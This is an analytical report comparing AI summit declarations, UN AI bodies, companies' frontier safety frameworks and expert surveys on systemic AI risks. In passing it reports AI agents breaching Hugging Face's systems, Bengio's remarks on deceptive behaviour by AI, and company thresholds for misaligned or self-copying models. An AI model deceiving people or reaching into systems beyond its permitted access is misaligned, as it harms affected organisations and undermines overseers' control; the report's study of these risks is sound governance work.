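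The endorsers include the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Iran. What they agreed on is correspondingly modest. The declaration has fewer than a thousand words, and "voluntary" is ten of them. Its endorsers "take note" of most of the documents and schemes that accompanied the summit, and "recognize" the rest. The ones most relevant to the seven risks are:

- On the R&D divide, they take note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a "voluntary and non-binding framework" to promote access to basic AI resources. They also take note of a network through which scientific institutions can pool their capacity for AI research.
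- On jobs, they take note of guiding principles for reskilling and a playbook on developing the workforce, which "would support participants in preparation for a future AI driven economy".
- On the environment, they acknowledge AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources and underscore the importance of efficient systems. They recognise that a set of voluntary principles "would guide us" towards such systems, and take note of a playbook on resilient infrastructure.

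In diplomatic language, taking note of a document expresses neither approval nor disapproval. A government that endorsed the declaration has therefore not adopted the charter, and it breaks no commitment if it ignores the playbooks. These documents could still be useful, since a labour ministry with no experience of AI may well prefer a practical guide to a vague promise from its head of state.

The environmental principles come closest to a firmer commitment, because the endorsers say the principles would guide them. They still score 1 because they set no target and assign no tasks, and unlike in Paris, there is no arrangement to measure the problem.

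The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft circulated to EU delegations on 10 February, is almost identical to the final version and already has the "take note" passages. The weak verbs therefore did not result from a last-minute dispute among leaders. They may have been negotiated earlier, or India may have proposed them from the start to attract as many countries as possible.

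The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the New Delhi text. In the section on "Secure and Trusted AI", the endorsers recognise the importance of security, voluntary measures by industry and "appropriate policy frameworks". They also recognise the development of a Trusted AI Commons, a collection of technical tools and good practices. Some of those tools might help to keep AI systems under control, but the section is too general to count as a mention of loss of control. Privacy and copyright are also missing. The playbook on resilient infrastructure could be relevant to single points of failure, but the endorsers do not mention dependence on a few companies.

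### Did the commitments become looser?

The strongest promises in the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement concern severe risks from frontier models. In Paris, the strongest promises shifted to access, energy and jobs. The New Delhi text covers much the same subjects as the Paris one, in weaker language.

The move to these broader subjects does not easily explain why the summits became vaguer. The Paris commitments on jobs and energy scored 2, as high as any on loss of control had scored, and those on the R&D divide scored 3. Commitments on these risks became firmer and then looser within a year, while the subject stayed roughly the same. The summits stopped making commitments on loss of control.

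The number and mix of signatories may matter more. Only the Bletchley and New Delhi texts have the support of both the United States and China. The most concrete passages are in the Seoul text, on thresholds, which China did not support, and in the Paris text, on the public interest platform, which the United States did not support. A smaller or more like-minded group can presumably agree on more. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a split that will make it harder for future meetings to produce concrete texts that both countries support.

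But both powers were at Bletchley, and the countries there still "resolved" to do things, so the powers' presence doesn't explain the differences between the texts either. Bletchley was also a first meeting, of 28 countries, and they resolved mostly to keep talking and researching. With only five texts that differ in so many ways, any explanation is partly guesswork.

None of the texts governments have issued at the AI summits contains a condition that would trigger action or a duty that anyone could enforce.

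### The UN's scientific panel

The Paris signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to two new United Nations bodies, which member states had agreed to create in September 2024 as part of a broader agreement, the Global Digital Compact. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which produced the study of the Hugging Face incident. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and others. The UN General Assembly defined what each body does in a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

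The panel's task is to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. Each year it writes one summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. It also updates the General Assembly on its work up to twice a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

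The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has limits similar to those of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, who leads the report, also co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Unlike the report, the panel also covers the benefits of AI, and the General Assembly appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The UN has no right to review or approve the panel's findings.

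The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first overview, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, after only three months of work. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in AI's capabilities. It also describes the evidence dilemma in nearly the same terms as the International AI Safety Report. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and said that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm.

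The panel groups its findings into seven areas, including economic implications and "security, systems and environmental implications". This partly fills the gap left when the 2026 Report dropped most of the systemic risks. Privacy would fit in the area for human rights, information and democracy. No area's title mentions copyright or market concentration, though the panel may cover them under economic implications.

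In September, the panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident, its first on a single subject. The panel warned that a local failure of AI agents could spread across organisations and national borders, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. It also reviewed practices in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which rely on incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, argued that AI needs adapted versions of these practices as well as new ones.

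This is about as close to a recommendation as a non-prescriptive body can come, and governments could use it as advice. However, the panel's work is level 2 at most on the scale of commitment, because the panel studies risks and cannot require a response to them.

### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its purpose, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and to facilitate open discussion of AI governance. This discussion should help AI serve the UN's development goals and close digital divides. The Dialogue has no mandate to set rules.

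CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the meeting drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Others put the number of participants at over 4,200. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the opening to ask for more access for the billions of people AI has so far left out. He also said that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust" and put safety first, above all the safety of children. The president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, spoke about sexual deepfakes of women and girls, which the International AI Safety Report classifies as malicious use rather than as a systemic risk.

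The main document is a summary by the co-chairs. It records the discussions and the points on which views seemed to converge, including the need to bridge AI divides, build capacity and infrastructure, and protect human rights and children. Such a summary is weaker than a summit declaration because governments do not sign it.

Even the convergence on human rights looks doubtful from the delegations' statements. Three international lawyers compared some of these statements in *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. The lawyers also found little in the statements about where governments could work to prevent AI from threatening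 peace and security. A similar disagreement may help explain why the New Delhi Declaration, which has 91 endorsers, does not mention human rights.

The delegations did share an interest in access to AI technology and in the ability to govern it. EJIL: Talk! suggests that this is where the Dialogue could produce commitments, since it fits the UN's work on development. That seems plausible, and it could help narrow the R&D divide if "access" came to include the means to develop AI, not just the use of chatbots built in other countries.

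Neither UN body can bind a government. The panel may not prescribe policies, and the Dialogue's mandate covers only discussion. Delegations can propose anything there, and if a proposal won enough support, governments could pursue a resolution or treaty negotiations, but only outside the Dialogue.

### Geneva in 2027

The next AI summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates at the UN Dialogue, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027 and will have the panel's next annual report to consider. Delegations will therefore have a new scientific assessment by the time of the Geneva summit, but perhaps only a few weeks to respond to it.

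Switzerland wants to emphasise everyone's participation in AI, including that of developing countries, as Rösti explained in La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). This aim bears on the R&D divide. Rösti also wants closer links between rule-making, science, technology and practical uses, and governance that is "operational". It is still unclear what "operational" will mean, but if specific governments take on specific tasks, the Geneva summit could produce firmer commitments than the New Delhi summit did.

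The Swiss government settled the broad outline of the 2027 Geneva AI summit on 12 August 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the particle physics laboratory CERN, will lead the work, and the government plans to spend nearly 6 million Swiss francs on organising the event, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

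## What have AI companies promised?

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to hold back a model if they can't keep its risk below a threshold. The joint texts that governments issued at the AI summits contain no condition that would trigger action.

Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government added more names to its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

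### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

The text in AGORA has eight numbered clauses, and most of them leave the company some room.

| Clause | What each company undertakes | Room for manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess the risks of its frontier models, including before release | It assesses them before and during training only "as appropriate" |
| II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and monitor how close its models are | It chooses the thresholds, though it should explain how and give specific examples |
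| III | Explain how it will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds | It chooses the safeguards |
| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all | It judges for itself how much risk remains |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | No amount |
| VI | Keep to clauses I–V, and assign staff and resources to them | No outside check |
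| VII | Be open about how it carries out clauses I–VI | It may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its compliance | "If at all", so a company could answer that they don't |

Clause IV, which earned the text its level 4, is only as strict as the thresholds that the company sets under clause II.

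The companies had a lot of freedom over what the thresholds would measure. An endnote allows them to use a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors, provided that someone could check whether a model has crossed the threshold. The text doesn't define "severe risks". The wording therefore allowed a company to set a threshold for how many hospitals depend on its model.

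Societal risks appear once, in the introduction. The companies affirm, in a list of good practices such as red-teaming and protecting unreleased models from theft, that they will "prioritize research on societal risks posed by frontier AI models and systems". The grade of 2 is generous, because the sentence doesn't name jobs, market concentration or any other risk on the Report's list. The promise of openness in clause VII covers only clauses I–VI, not the introduction, so a company that did no such research would not have to disclose that.

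### How many companies published a framework?

The signatories promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with a published policy. The policy versions included suggest that the list dates from about late 2025, well after the deadline.

Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two are Magic and NVIDIA. Six original signatories therefore have no policy on the list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Some of them may have published something that METR did not count, or have done so since. But on these figures, more than a third of the original signatories missed a deadline they had set themselves.

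METR lists no policy from any Chinese developer, so the comparison that follows is between three American companies.

### What the frameworks cover

The three documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to the models of its laboratory Google DeepMind. All three companies have revised their documents. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its revisions, and the first version of Google's framework (Google DeepMind, 2024) had a rather different list of risks.

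| Framework | Risks with thresholds | Added | Dropped or downgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons (two thresholds); misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | Automated AI research (2024); a separate threshold for misalignment (2026) | Nuclear and radiological weapons; AI that copies itself and adapts |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Self-improvement as a category of its own | Persuasion dropped; nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy and self-copying moved to a list for further research |
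| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Manipulation; misalignment; weapons other than biological ones | Autonomy as a domain of its own |

OpenAI's version is the oldest, but the company was still applying it in September 2026. It had announced a revision the month before.

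None of the three has a threshold for jobs, inequality, market concentration or any of the other systemic risks in the Report, and none mentions them as risks. Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest, with a reference to "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". That could include a widening gap between countries, but the examples of research include weapons development and AI itself, so Anthropic seems to have security in mind. Google refers several times to "structural risks" without defining them.

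Anthropic and Google point out that the frameworks are not their only policies. Anthropic mentions its research on societal impacts and its rules for users, and Google mentions its AI Principles. So leaving the systemic risks out of the frameworks doesn't show that the two companies consider them unimportant. But commitments with a test and a trigger are the strongest that companies have adopted voluntarily, and these cover loss of control but none of the six systemic risks.

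All three companies do measure one kind of automation, that of their own staff. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Google's is met if a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. OpenAI's lower threshold for self-improvement is met if a model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career assistant. A company that can tell when AI could replace its engineers could presumably make a similar assessment for call-centre workers. But these thresholds address the risk that AI research becomes too fast for humans to oversee, not the loss of jobs. When a model crosses one, the company tightens security or has to argue that the model is safe.

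### Why slow harms don't qualify

OpenAI is the most explicit about how it chooses which risks get a threshold. A risk must meet five criteria. There must be a plausible route to the harm, OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant capabilities, and the harm must be severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

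Job losses might meet the severity criterion. If five million people each lost $40,000 a year in wages, the total would be $200 billion, although OpenAI might reply that lower wages for some people are not the same as damage to the economy. Job losses would almost certainly fail the last criterion, because people lose work over months or years and governments can at least try to help them through benefits or retraining. Market concentration fails for the same reason, and it is also hardly new.

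A single point of failure is a harder case. If a fault in one model stopped hospitals and banks at the same time, the harm would be immediate and could well be severe. But OpenAI requires capability tests that closely track the potential for harm, and no test of what a model can do will measure how many hospitals rely on it.

A sensible reason for a rule about speed is that a company that waits for evidence of a biological attack will act too late, whereas a fall in translators' pay leaves time to respond. Google reasons similarly about manipulation, which it includes on an exploratory basis. It recommends only moderate security for models that are very good at changing people's beliefs, partly because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself. But a slow harm can still be very large, and if every company leaves it to society, someone outside the companies needs a plan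 for dealing with it.

OpenAI's first framework, for example, had a threshold for persuasion. The company removed it in 2025, saying that the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It still bans political manipulation with its products and investigates misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but argued that this doesn't relieve OpenAI of responsibility. That seems right, since a risk can need action from both society and the company. The same argument would apply to most of the Report's systemic risks.

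A year later, in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit with new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI presumably included manipulation because of the legal requirements, since it had already decided against including persuasion voluntarily.

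Company frameworks have in turn served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. If so, the law may be less likely to cover risks that companies leave out, although legislators can add them, as they did with manipulation.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Clause IV has proved hard to keep in its original form. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the whole policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

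The February 2026 rewrite changed this. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that on its own it cannot commit to the second list. It promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk and it has yet to match them. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

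Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, they will set the pace of development and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but it also suits a company that would rather not stop. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

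The other two companies have kept similar flexibility. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Google may take into account that other public models are as capable and less well protected. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the April revision as an improvement, but notes that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

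None of this clearly breaches the Seoul text, which allows a company to change its approach if it explains why in public. But the commitment is weaker than a reader of clause IV in 2024 would have expected. It remains at level 4 because it still includes a test and an action that depends on the result.

There is some evidence that companies can act on these promises. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a model with "Critical" cyber capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, it determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement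 learning run on hold. New monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating.

The halt was only partial, since some training of Astra continued under stricter security. OpenAI's agents had also breached Hugging Face's systems, which was a second reason to slow down, so the threshold only partly explains the decision. Even so, the company accepted costs and delays, and no company has made a comparable promise to slow down because of a model's expected effect on employment.

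### The New Delhi commitments

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026 do cover jobs, but they require much less. Indian developers signed them as well as the large American ones, and IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* names Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket.

In the first commitment, which Global Government Forum calls "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage", the companies pledge to publish usage data by the Geneva summit. According to The Asia Group, they are also to develop richer measures of how AI spreads through the global economy.

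These details give no reason to raise the pledge above level 2. The companies keep flexibility over their tools and methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. If one company counted conversations by occupation and another counted paying customers by country, a labour ministry would struggle to combine the two. *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has long recommended collecting such data, calls for standardised monitoring, which would avoid that problem. Even with standardised figures, a developer could see that an accountancy firm uses its model for tax returns, but not whether the firm then dismissed anyone.

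The second commitment, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", is to improve how companies test AI across languages, cultures and local conditions. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call it the first of its kind and a clear, though nonbinding, requirement. They credit years of research and advocacy for it.

This promise is also level 2. A company that tests its model in Tamil and finds that it performs poorly has kept the promise, which sets no pass mark and doesn't require the company to improve the model.

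It is less obvious which risk the testing addresses. Poor answers in Tamil are closest to what the Report calls unreliable output or bias, which are malfunctions and not among the seven risks compared here. Better tests could help a little with the AI R&D divide if they showed that local developers such as Sarvam serve Indian users better than foreign developers. They could equally help an American company improve its Tamil and win those users, which would leave India more dependent on foreign technology.

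### Reporting through the Hiroshima framework

The signatories are expected to report progress through existing channels, such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, according to The Asia Group. The OECD runs this framework, which grew out of a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed on the code in 2023 under Japan's presidency.

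The framework is a voluntary questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. Developers describe how they identify and manage risks, protect their systems, deal with incidents and help people recognise AI-generated content. They also describe their research on safety and societal risks, and what they do to make AI benefit people more widely.

The questions cover more than the frontier safety frameworks do, and they let companies write about jobs or access in poorer countries. But a company that describes very little activity can still complete the questionnaire, so it is level 2 at most. It also seems poorly suited to the New Delhi data, because it collects descriptions of a company's practices and a labour ministry would want statistics.

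### Can a developer answer only for its own models?

The usual defence of these gaps is that a developer controls its own models but not the economy. It can stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, but it doesn't decide whether an insurance company dismisses its claims staff, and if the developer withheld its model, the insurer could buy another. On this view, governments are responsible for dealing with jobs and inequality, and an AI company couldn't keep promises about them.

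This is a good argument against promising an outcome, such as a stable level of employment, but companies can still promise what they will do themselves. Anthropic says it can't keep catastrophic risk low by itself, yet it has a detailed policy on what it will do about its own share of that risk.

Besides choosing how to train a model, a developer sets its prices, including what a university in Kenya pays, and decides which countries get access. It also decides how quickly a product reaches the market, whether to sell it as a replacement for staff or as a tool for them, and what to lobby for. A promise about any of these choices would concern the company's own conduct, so it could reach level 3 without the company having any control over the labour market.

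The companies' documents support this reply, at least on lobbying. Anthropic lists policy advocacy among the ways it will pursue its recommendations for the industry. OpenAI described persuasion as a problem for society and said it was working with legislators to support state bills in Florida and California on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. Its planned responses to a model with Critical biological capabilities include contributing to better public policy and preparedness for pandemics. A company could promise the same kind of effort on retraining or unemployment insurance.

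Good promises of this kind would be harder to write, partly because they involve awkward trade-offs. Low prices in poor countries would widen access to AI but might also speed up job losses there. A slower release would give workers time, but the company could lose the market to a rival, as in Anthropic's case. Setting prices together would probably raise problems under competition law, so each company would have to promise alone. A dominant company also has little reason to promise to become less dominant. The Seoul signatories still wrote thresholds for weapons and loss of control, where they faced similar difficulties.

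## How wide is the gap when researchers measure it?

Researchers based mainly at MIT FutureTech, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, have tried to measure how serious each AI risk is and how many companies outside the frontier laboratories have noticed it. A close reading of summit declarations and company policies can show whether a promise exists, but it can't establish either of these. The researchers asked 272 experts to rate AI risks, then looked for the same risks in the public documents of 200 large companies. Some of the researchers also work on a project that searches laws and policy documents for these risks.

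These studies all use the same list of risks, so their results are easy to compare. But several of the people who wrote the list also ran the studies, so the findings are less independent than readers might assume from the number of publications.

### The list of 24 risks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combines existing classifications of AI risks into one. The March 2026 version takes 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorts most of the risks into 24 kinds.

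The 24 kinds only partly match the seven risks from the International AI Safety Report. Privacy and environmental damage have close equivalents. Labour market disruption is nearest to "inequality and unemployment", which also includes worse working conditions. The nearest match for both market concentration and the AI R&D divide is "power centralisation", in which AI concentrates power and resources among those who own or control it. Copyright fits best under "devaluation of human creativity".

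Active loss of control is closest to "AI misalignment", and passive loss of control is closest to "loss of human agency", in which people delegate key decisions to AI. Single points of failure have no separate entry, although the entry on risks from interacting AI systems mentions cascading failures.

### What the experts expect by 2030

A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds. Experts answer anonymously and explain their reasoning, then see the other answers and may change their own. This clears up some misunderstandings and makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the group.

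*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed every round. They rated the severity of a risk only if they had relevant knowledge. More of the 272 had expertise in misalignment (125) than in inequality and unemployment (66).

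For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was in the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

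| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Over 10% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | Over 10% | 12% |

"Competitive dynamics" means developers or states putting speed ahead of safety as they race to build and release AI. It is not on the Report's list, though it can contribute to passive loss of control.

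Under business as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10%. One was weapons and cyberattacks, and another was AI with dangerous capabilities. The other three were power centralisation, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. Together, these three correspond to the four systemic risks for which the Report has no list of pointers.

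Saeri and colleagues are cautious about concluding that these risks are harder to reduce, because a risk with a higher starting figure also has further to fall. Starting figures can't explain why the figure for competitive dynamics fell by ten points and the one for power centralisation by only seven, since power centralisation started slightly higher. But different experts rated the two risks, and the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval for power centralisation under business as usual runs from 12% to 25%.

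A bigger problem is that the researchers deliberately kept the description of the second scenario short, so each expert had to imagine what the efforts would be. One wrote that pragmatic mitigations "target safety, not competition", and that antitrust action is slow. If many others assumed the same, the 11% for power centralisation partly reflects the usual measures, and a government that broke up a dominant company might do better.

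### How far to trust the percentages

The figures for jobs are especially hard to interpret. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the loss would reach $100 billion and count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole were flourishing. The scale counts lost wages but not gains. "Severe" harm, one level down, starts at $100 million, which 2,000 people would reach if each lost $50,000 in pay. Yet the experts put the chance of severe or catastrophic harm from inequality and unemployment at only 47%, so they can hardly have applied the financial thresholds literally.

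The choice of experts probably pushes the estimates up. People who work on AI risk may do so because it worries them, and some participants nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. In forecasting tournaments, estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but those tournaments used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

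A bias that raises every figure wouldn't necessarily change the order of the risks. A separate question gives some reassurance about the order, because all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that worried them most. Power centralisation came second with 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks with 26.8%. But the panel had little direct experience to draw on when judging inequality between countries. Of the experts who gave their region, 167 were from North America and Europe, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa.

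### Whom the experts hold responsible

The experts rated developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) as most responsible for dealing with the risks. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable, but gave the public little responsibility.

The experts rated developers' responsibility for each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.9 for misalignment, 4.8 for competitive dynamics, 4.2 for power centralisation, and 4.0 for inequality and unemployment. Companies that deploy AI averaged 3.9 for inequality and unemployment. The experts therefore held developers about as responsible for lost jobs as the companies that use their models to replace staff, which conflicts with the argument that a developer is responsible only for its own models.

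Some of the panel disagreed. One expert compared chatbot makers to solar cell manufacturers, who the expert thought owe nothing to coal miners who lose their jobs. By that reasoning, a call centre that adopts chatbots should look after its own workers.

The study can't settle this, partly because a single rating combined whether an actor ought to lead, whether it has the means, and how far it causes the harm. A developer could score 4 on jobs because its models cause the disruption, even if it has no good way to help the people affected. The researchers also describe disagreement about responsibility as mostly a matter of values, so more data wouldn't resolve it.

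### What large companies acknowledge

In *Unmitigated?* (October 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues examined whether companies publicly acknowledge these risks. They sampled the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025, plus 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. To estimate figures for the top 1,000, they counted each randomly drawn company nine times.

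The researchers collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and extracted the passages that mentioned AI. They then used GPT-5.2, a language model, to classify each passage by whether the company recognised any of the 24 risks. A vague reference to "privacy concerns" did not count unless the company linked it to AI. Human reviewers checked the results for every company and every risk. The researchers also emailed 173 companies to ask for corrections, and 16 replied.

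To test the model, people independently coded a sample of 500 passages. The model agreed with the human coders better than they agreed with each other on whether a passage acknowledged any risk. The coders' agreement with each other was sometimes modest, with a Cohen's kappa as low as 0.43 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

The results therefore depend somewhat on how strictly researchers define an acknowledgement. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a similar project on annual reports, counts a passage that only vaguely connects AI to a risk as a weak signal. With this more lenient rule, the totals would probably be higher.

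Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. Companies acknowledged discrimination most often, at 41% of the top 100. The next table gives the figures for the entries closest to the Report's seven risks. The experts' column shows the chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual, and the last column covers the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI.

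| Risk in the Report | Closest entry on the MIT list | Experts' estimate | Top 100 companies acknowledging it | Developers acknowledging it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour market disruption | Inequality and unemployment | 47% | 3% | 1 of 13 |
| AI R&D divide, market concentration | Power centralisation | 50% | 0% | 0 of 13 |
| Environmental damage | Environmental harm | 40% | 16% | 7 of 13 |
| Loss of privacy | Loss of privacy | 44% | 26% | 9 of 13 |
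| Copyright infringement | Devaluation of human creativity | 37% | 25% | 9 of 13 |
| Loss of control (active) | AI misalignment | 39% | 2% | 2 of 13 |
| Loss of control (passive) | Loss of human agency | 36% | 4% | 2 of 13 |

None of the 200 companies acknowledged power centralisation. Only Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch information company outside the top 100, acknowledged competitive dynamics, warning that some vendors might cut corners to stay competitive. Three companies in the top 100, including JPMorgan Chase and IBM, acknowledged inequality and unemployment. JPMorgan's annual report says that AI and automation "may lead to workforce displacement".

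The higher figures also need some caution. Many of the published examples under devaluation of human creativity concern a company's own legal position rather than the illustrators whose pictures trained the model. Walt Disney and L'Oréal, for instance, worry about whether copyright will protect work made with AI. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of American annual filings, likewise found that companies wrote mainly about legal and competitive risks.

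### Severity and acknowledgement

Saeri and colleagues tested whether companies more often acknowledged the risks that experts rated more severe. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rho, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. They found a rho of −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.28.

The interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, and it excludes a strong positive relationship. Even at the upper end, one ranking would account for only about 8% of the variation in the other (0.28² ≈ 0.08). The relationship could still be weakly positive, or fairly strongly negative, with companies acknowledging the worst risks least. The researchers call severity and acknowledgement "uncorrelated" in the sense that they detected no correlation, which does not show that none exists.

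The test also covered only 23 risks. The researchers left out the welfare of AI systems because the experts' answers on it were unreliable. The experts' estimates of severe or catastrophic harm all lie between 29% and 54%, so a small change in opinion could move a risk several places in the ranking. Such ranking errors tend to bring a correlation closer to zero.

The zero for power centralisation doesn't depend on any of this, and neither does the contrast among the 13 developers, of which 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment. In the top 100, the chance that a company acknowledged a risk rose by about 7 percentage points with each extra point of vulnerability that experts gave its sector on a five-point scale. But companies still failed to mention a risk 77% of the time when the experts had rated their sector "extremely vulnerable" to it.

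### Mitigations without a risk attached

Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described at least one measure to reduce AI risks. Only 68 acknowledged any of the 24 risks, so at least three described a measure without acknowledging any of them. The researchers had planned to match each measure to the risk it addressed, but gave up because companies rarely provided enough detail.

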